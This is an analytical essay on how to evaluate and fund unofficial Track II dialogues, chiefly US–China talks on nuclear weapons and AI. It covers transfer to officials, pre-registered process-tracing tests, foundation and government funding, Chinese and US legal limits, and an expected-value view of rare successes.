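Dalia Dassa Kaye, who has studied unofficial talks in the Middle East, looks for their main effect in a country's policy elite. In a passage that Founders Pledge quotes, she describes it as a network of influential people "more receptive to ideas supportive of cooperative security". A funder could survey such people, but their views matter only if someone in power asks for them. The Chinese nuclear experts who, by Roberts's account, unanimously favoured official talks were such a network, but the Party leadership still refused to hold them.

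Peter Jones uses Herbert Kelman's list of effects, most of which are easier to check. An evaluator can count how many participants later join official negotiations and look for the dialogue's proposals in official texts. A better political climate is much harder to attribute to a few meetings.

Esra Cuhadar studied transfer by comparing four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues that dealt with the same conflict in similar ways, whereas most research on the subject consists of single case studies. According to Fisher and colleagues' summary, transfer to only one side hampered a dialogue's success, however close its participants were to their leaders. Transfer also failed when decision-makers were unwilling to press the ideas in negotiations. Official mediators, particularly the Americans, were important in carrying ideas across. Four cases from one conflict are too few to settle the matter, but the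 finding about one-sided transfer is worrying for the AI dialogues, because nearly all the public evidence of debriefing comes from Americans.

Measuring transfer alone could encourage conveners to invite the wrong people. Herman Kraft, whom Fisher and colleagues also cite, describes an "autonomy dilemma", in which participants close to officials have more influence but think less critically. A convener whose funding depended on transfer could invite only people who repeat what their governments already believe, and whose ideas would reach officials easily without changing anything.

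Organisers also have their own goals. Santoro says the US–China nuclear dialogues should work towards an official dialogue on the subject and then support it. That standard is clear, but the dialogues do poorly by it, since the official round of November 2023 led to no lasting talks. RAND's 2023 report on US–China dialogues reviews their record and the criteria for success, and recommends a new dialogue on long-term coexistence to help stem the decline in relations. According to Founders Pledge, it also stresses that participants on each side should be of equivalent rank. A convener can check this before the meeting, but it shows only that the meeting was well planned. Meeting the checklist for designing dialogues in *Incorporating Best Practices into Design and Facilitation of Track Two Initiatives* would also show only good planning.

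The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Valuing peace* (2017) proposes a more practical mix of methods for mediators. Peers review the mediation team's judgements, someone assesses whether the project's strategy makes sense, and the team measures observable results wherever it can. Peer review is useful for things that no document records, such as whether a participant seemed to be speaking under instructions. But experienced mediators may share an optimism about mediation, so they shouldn't be the only judges.

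### A test to set before the first meeting

Process tracing means testing a causal claim by looking for evidence of each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. People usually do this years later, when they already know the outcome and can easily find steps that seem to lead to it. A funder could avoid much of this problem by specifying the test in advance.

Suppose a convener wants money for a dialogue meant to bring about a US–China agreement on advance notice of missile launches. The grant could require the following:

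1. Before the first meeting, an outside researcher records what each government has said about launch notices and asks any officials who will talk whether they are already considering them.
2. The convener names the decision it hopes for, the offices that would have to make it, and a deadline.
3. The convener lists several similar measures that the dialogue will not discuss. If the two governments adopt those just as readily, a general improvement in relations is the likelier explanation.
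4. After each round, participants note privately which ideas were new to them and whether they changed their minds.
5. Each delegation keeps a log of which officials it briefed, when, and what it gave them.
6. At the deadline, a researcher with no ties to the convener asks officials where they first heard the idea, and compares any official text with the dialogue's drafts.

Some of this evidence would be much more informative than the rest. Suppose the governments reach an agreement, and the evaluator initially puts the chance that its terms came from the dialogue at 10%. If they did, the logs would almost certainly include a briefing to officials (say, 95%). But conveners brief officials all the time, so the logs might well include one even if the terms came from elsewhere (say, 70%). Finding a briefing would therefore raise the probability only to about 13%, while finding none would lower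 it to about 2%.

An unusual detail would be much more informative, for example if the dialogue had proposed 52 hours' notice and the official agreement used the same figure. If the chance of such a match is 60% when the terms came from the dialogue and 5% when they didn't, the match raises the probability that the dialogue was their source from 10% to 57%.

By this standard, the black-box proposal of 1962 provides good evidence, because the idea was distinctive. The narrow wording of the Lima statement is much weaker evidence, because it was an obvious compromise. Even a perfect match of terms wouldn't prove that the governments would have failed to agree without the dialogue. The interviews and the list of similar measures would help answer that question but not settle it.

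Participants may speak less freely if they know that someone is keeping records for the test, and Chinese delegates may be unable to say whom they briefed. The evaluator could keep the logs confidential for some years and give the funder only a summary. If one side won't take part, the evaluator should report that half of the evidence is missing rather than assume that transfer took place.

### Counting failures, and a treaty that one side broke

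A funder would also need to publish the results of dialogues that failed. The US–China nuclear dialogue had regular meetings and well-connected participants for fifteen years but didn't produce lasting official talks. Someone who studied only Pugwash and the ABM Treaty might conclude that such meetings and participants are enough. Inclusive Peace's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023) is a better model in this respect because it examines obstacles to transfer as well as effective transfer, in the unresolved wars in Yemen and Syria.

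Even deciding which cases are successes can be difficult. Founders Pledge reports that Pugwash gets credit for "possibly" influencing the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. That September, Mikhail Millionshchikov listed the convention among Pugwash's achievements. An evaluator who counted treaties would have recorded it as a success.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. An evaluator who counted weapons would eventually have recorded a failure, but only after many years. The convention had no inspection system that might have revealed the programme sooner.

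There is no evidence that Pugwash meetings encouraged the expansion, and Moscow might have built just as many weapons without a treaty. The convention may also have restrained other countries. But if Soviet leaders suspected an American trick, as Ken Alibek's account suggests, the scientists' contacts had not reassured them as such dialogues are supposed to.

A funder should therefore judge a dialogue by what governments do as well as what they sign, and have the evaluator look again several years later. This will be easier for some subjects than others, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a laboratory is growing or what an AI developer is training a model to do.

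## Why do foundations pay for these dialogues instead of governments?

Governments often pay for unofficial dialogues. The Pentagon funded the US–China nuclear talks for fifteen years, and Canada funded more than a dozen projects in Asia for about as long. Private money matters most when a government has lost interest in a subject or doesn't want to be seen sponsoring a meeting. Some of the other reasons supporters give for private funding are weaker than they sound.

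### What a dialogue costs

Foundations can pay for expenses that a government would find harder to justify to taxpayers. Founders Pledge defends paying for business-class flights, expensive hotels and participants' fees because senior people may not come without them. It says a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including a week of hotel and conference rooms and briefings before and after.

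Founders Pledge has made or advised on grants of $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue, $100,000 for a dialogue organised by Carnegie China, and €115,000 for a session on AI and biology. Other foundations have paid for dialogues since 2025:

- In September 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) approved $400,000 for a US–China Track II dialogue on Taiwan, $300,000 for a US–China dialogue on high technology, and $400,000 for the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue.
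- In March 2026 it renewed a three-year grant of $600,000 for unofficial talks on Asian security, according to the recipient, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP (2026)).
- The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

These sums are small even for the donors. The three dialogue grants that the Carnegie Corporation approved at its September 2025 meeting came to $1.1 million, less than 2% of the total it approved there.

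The larger sums that donors announce for nuclear risk are mostly for work other than dialogues. In April 2025 a group led by the Carnegie Corporation pledged $10.2 million (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The group included Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens, Founders Pledge and an anonymous donor, and its first call offered $50,000 to $750,000 per project (ASEEES, *Information Sessions*, 2025). In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced $8.2 million for twenty organisations, but the projects it described were mainly research, training and crisis simulations. Coefficient Giving's April 2025 grant of $443,732 to the Carnegie Endowment was also for research, on AI governance (Good Ventures, *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, 2025).

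### Governments that have paid

Governments do sometimes pay for these dialogues, as Canada's did. In *Building Cooperative Security in Asia Pacific*, Evans, Dewitt and Job (2024) describe fourteen projects they helped to organise between 1989 and 2005. The projects involved about sixty meetings in Asia and more than twenty in Canada, and made a special effort to include Chinese and North Korean experts. Together they cost about a million dollars a year, mostly from Canada's foreign ministry and aid agency. That is roughly $190,000 a meeting, about the same as a privately funded session, although the money also paid for research.

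Evans and his colleagues call the steady support through changes of government "essential and unusual", but it did not last. Canada was a founding member of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a Track II forum, but its participation has lapsed twice. A former Canadian co-chair told parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that full participation would cost $100,000 a year. Canada was providing nothing at the time and was in arrears.

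The co-chair also gave an example of what the funding could achieve. A Canadian team had briefed the forum on air defence identification zones, areas where a country requires approaching aircraft to identify themselves. Someone in China's foreign ministry later wrote that the work had helped persuade Beijing not to declare another one over the South China Sea, a zone the Chinese military wanted. This claim is more specific than most of its kind, and it came from the Chinese side. But the message may have been partly a courtesy, the co-chair was asking for money, and China had other reasons to avoid alarming its neighbours.

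Other governments have also supported unofficial talks. In 1993 Norway's foreign ministry backed the secret meetings that produced the Oslo accords, using a research institute as cover. Switzerland supported the Geneva Initiative, an unofficial draft peace treaty that Israelis and Palestinians published in 2003. Wilton Park, an agency of Britain's foreign ministry, holds off-the-record conferences on subjects including nuclear non-proliferation. In April 2025 Singapore's government hosted a conference on AI safety research whose final text had 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to China Focus.

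Most of these governments were not involved in the disputes, which made it easier for them to pay for talks. A Norwegian minister looks like a peacemaker for helping Israelis meet Palestinians, but an American president who pays for meetings with Iranians may look weak.

The rival state usually helps pay for these dialogues. The Soviet state supported its scientists at Pugwash, and the Chinese institutes in today's dialogues have ties to the state. When people call a dialogue "privately funded", they usually mean the Western side.

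Government money can also make a dialogue bigger and better connected. The US–China nuclear talks were large and had close contact with Washington while the Pentagon funded them, and were much smaller when they resumed with private money. But Santoro notes that the talks lost their funding partly because they were in decline.

### Do private talks need private money?

Governments can disown what happens at an unofficial meeting, as supporters say, but this depends mainly on who attends, not on who pays. Americans at the Pentagon-funded talks spoke in a private capacity, and Washington could have disowned any of them. In the Brookings podcast, David Edelman compares Track II to the United Nations' expert groups on cybersecurity, which are official bodies, though governments can accept some of their conclusions or none. Private funding makes a meeting a little easier to disown, because a hostile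 legislator can't find it in a government budget.

The political risk of talking to an adversary is a better explanation. It fits the Iran dialogue, which began within a year of the "axis of evil" speech, better than it fits the dialogues with China. The Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations all funded nuclear talks with the Chinese, through an agency little known to voters.

Foundations are also supposed to be more patient than governments. China Focus argues that US–China climate cooperation shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term, while the privately funded AI dialogues survived changes of president. But the climate work depended on official diplomacy and the AI dialogues are unofficial, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of private money. The Pentagon funded dialogues for fifteen years without getting the official talks it wanted, whereas recent foundation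 grants run for one to three years. Founders Pledge lists as an open question how donors can commit for longer and still hold conveners to account. Some foundations do fund dialogues for the long term, as Kettering did with the Dartmouth Conference, but being independent of voters doesn't guarantee that they will.

Money from outside both governments may look more neutral, and Founders Pledge suggests that several donors together may arouse less suspicion than one. But many of the donors are American, and the Minderoo Foundation is from Australia, a US ally. Although Cyrus Eaton's money was private, he didn't look neutral to American scientists. Chinese officers attended talks paid for by the Pentagon, so neutral money is evidently not essential, though it might help with more cautious participants.

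The last reason Founders Pledge gives is that foreign donors have few other ways to influence policy in China. A foundation can pay think tanks in Washington to argue for a policy, but doing the same in Beijing may be illegal, look like foreign interference, or mean giving money to an organisation close to the Party. A dialogue lets an American scientist put the argument directly to Chinese experts who advise their government. This is a strong reason for donors to choose dialogues over other projects in China, but it doesn't explain why the money must be private, since the Pentagon's talks gave Americans the same access.

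### What Chinese and American law allow

The main Chinese restriction is a law on overseas non-governmental organisations that took effect in January 2017. It covers foundations and think tanks from outside mainland China and puts the police in charge of them. To work in the mainland, an organisation must either register an office, which requires the approval of a Chinese body that agrees to supervise it, or carry out a temporary activity with an eligible Chinese partner, which must file the plans with the police. The law bans overseas organisations from funding political activities. It also bans them from paying people in the mainland to act for them without following one of these procedures.

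Foreign donors still have some access to China. The Ford Foundation has a registered office in Beijing, and a foreign think tank can hold a meeting there with a suitable Chinese partner. Foreign organisations had more freedom before the law. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that Chinese nuclear institutions applied to international foundations for money to organise their own dialogues and train their students. Some of the young scientists who trained abroad in that period later played important roles in China's nuclear dialogues.

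Meeting in a third country, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have done, probably avoids most of the law's requirements for the meeting itself, but the Chinese participants still need permission to travel.

The American restriction, the Logan Act, is much older. It bars US citizens without government authorization from dealing with a foreign government or its agents to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors have charged only two people, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither.

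Read literally, the Logan Act could cover some Track 1.5 meetings. If a retired American diplomat urges a serving Chinese official to drop China's objections to nuclear talks, the diplomat is trying to influence a foreign government in a dispute with the United States, so whether the act applies could depend on whether Washington authorised the conversation. An American professor who makes the same argument to a Chinese professor faces less legal risk, unless a court decides that the Chinese professor is an agent of the state. A prosecution would also face serious constitutional objections on free speech grounds.

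The political risk from the Logan Act is greater than the legal one. In 2019 Trump said that John Kerry, the former secretary of state, should be prosecuted under the act for talking to Iranian officials. No prosecution followed, but such a threat could still deter a cautious foundation. Conveners can reduce the risk by keeping their government informed, discussing ideas, and leaving it to officials to make offers.

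### A bet on rare successes

Many donors would accept that most dialogues change nothing, but they argue that one large success could justify the money spent on all the failures. Founders Pledge points to the grants that helped lead to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. This example shows that philanthropy can contribute to a large success, but not that dialogues can, because the grants supported work on American policy.

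Suppose, for illustration, that donors pay for fifty sessions at $200,000 each, or $10 million in total, and would value one major improvement in policy at $1 billion. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts US government spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion a year, so $1 billion is less than 2% of one year's spending.

The value of the bet then depends on two probabilities. One is the chance that a major policy shifts in the direction the dialogue favoured. The other is the chance that, if it does shift, it would not have done so without the dialogue. Multiplying the two by $1 billion gives the expected benefit:

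| Chance of a major shift | Chance that the shift needed the dialogue | Expected benefit | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | $25 million | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | $5 million | No |
| 2% | 25% | $5 million | No |
| 2% | 5% | $1 million | No |

Supporters tend to leave out the second probability. The rough estimate was one in four for Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, which is among the best cases on record. It was one in ten for the AI dialogues and the Lima statement, a much smaller achievement than the treaty. A donor who counts every agreement that follows a dialogue as a success is in effect setting this probability at 100%, which would make the first row worth $100 million.

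The result also depends heavily on how much donors value success. If they value a shift at $10 billion, even the last row breaks even. Someone who thinks a dialogue might help prevent a nuclear war could set the value far higher and justify almost any budget. This is a reason to distrust the calculation when the probabilities are tiny, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

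Dialogues can do harm too. If the programme also has a 1% chance of causing an equally large setback, for example by spreading false information that speeds up an arms race, the expected benefit in every row falls by $10 million. The first row is still worthwhile, but the others become negative.

A session's chance of success also depends on the sessions before it. Participants in the US–China nuclear talks needed three to five years to speak with any candour. If a series needs about ten sessions to become useful, the $10 million that pays for fifty sessions buys five series. Fifty single meetings between strangers would probably achieve much less for the same money.

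The bet looks reasonable for a well-connected series on an important subject that officials are neglecting, but poor for another general discussion of US–China relations. Governments could make the same bet, since $10 million is trivial compared with their military budgets. After forty-nine fruitless meetings, a government official and a foundation's programme officer might both struggle to get money for the fiftieth.

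### When a large donor leaves

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear work for more than three decades when it announced in 2021 that it would stop. It gave about $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Toma estimates that the foundation provided about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear issues.

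The MacArthur Foundation ended its programme earlier than planned, explaining that a review had found its goals too ambitious to meet in the time allowed (*Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*). Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. After decades of patience, the foundation left partly because it could not see enough progress, although private donors are supposed to tolerate slow progress better than governments do.

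Before leaving, MacArthur committed about $30 million to a final three-year programme, whose aims included "helping sustain diplomatic dialogues", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Toma expected Longview to provide about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of roughly $5 million a year after 2023. The report nevertheless predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". A Founders Pledge fund helped pay for the report, which urges new donors to step in, so there was some incentive to emphasise the danger.

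The foundation's evaluators later interviewed 68 people, including grantees, outside experts and other funders. Of the ten core organisations in the final programme, nearly half had found some replacement money. Most still worried about whether they could continue as before, and a couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis. Some grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. Grantees said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* that nuclear security had suffered more than the other fields the foundation was leaving.

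These figures cover research, advocacy and training as well as dialogues, so they don't show how many meetings ended. But dialogues are especially vulnerable to gaps in funding. A research institute can resume a study after a year without money, while participants in a dialogue may retire or lose touch, and their successors have to build trust again.

### Who chooses the subjects and the people?

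Donors influence a dialogue even if they never attend. Founders Pledge advises funders to choose subjects such as nuclear war, biological security and dangerous new technologies, because it thinks a dialogue is only as valuable as its topic. That is sensible for a donor, but the other country may have different priorities, as China did at the official AI talks in Geneva. If donors pay mainly for discussions of extreme risks, unofficial talks may leave both sides unprepared for a dispute over export controls.

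Donors can also favour one group of experts over others. Founders Pledge acknowledges this risk and suggests supporting people with a range of views. The risk grows when the funder takes part, as Stephen Heintz of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund did in the Iran dialogue. According to the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), its president, James Chau, moderated several panels at the nuclear dialogue it supported in Beijing in December 2025. CUSEF is private, but its founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first leader under Chinese rule.

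No one decides how many dialogues there should be. If the twelve AI dialogues between China and the West each met twice a year at $200,000 a session, they would cost $4.8 million a year. Some overlap is useful, because participants can compare what they hear and one series can continue if another fails. But only a limited number of Chinese experts have both technical knowledge and access to officials, and each new series competes for their time. Founders Pledge has not settled how many dialogues would be too many.

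The public has little say in foundation-funded dialogues because a foundation answers mainly to its own board. By contrast, Congress can question an agency that pays for a dialogue, and the Pentagon eventually stopped paying for one that it thought was no longer worth the money. The meetings are also private, often for good reason. Before the 2024 talks in Thailand on military AI, participants asked DefenseScoop (2024) not to publish its story until the talks were over, to "protect the process". A donor could respect that and still publish the size of the grant, the names of the conveners and, a few years later, an independent assessment of the results.
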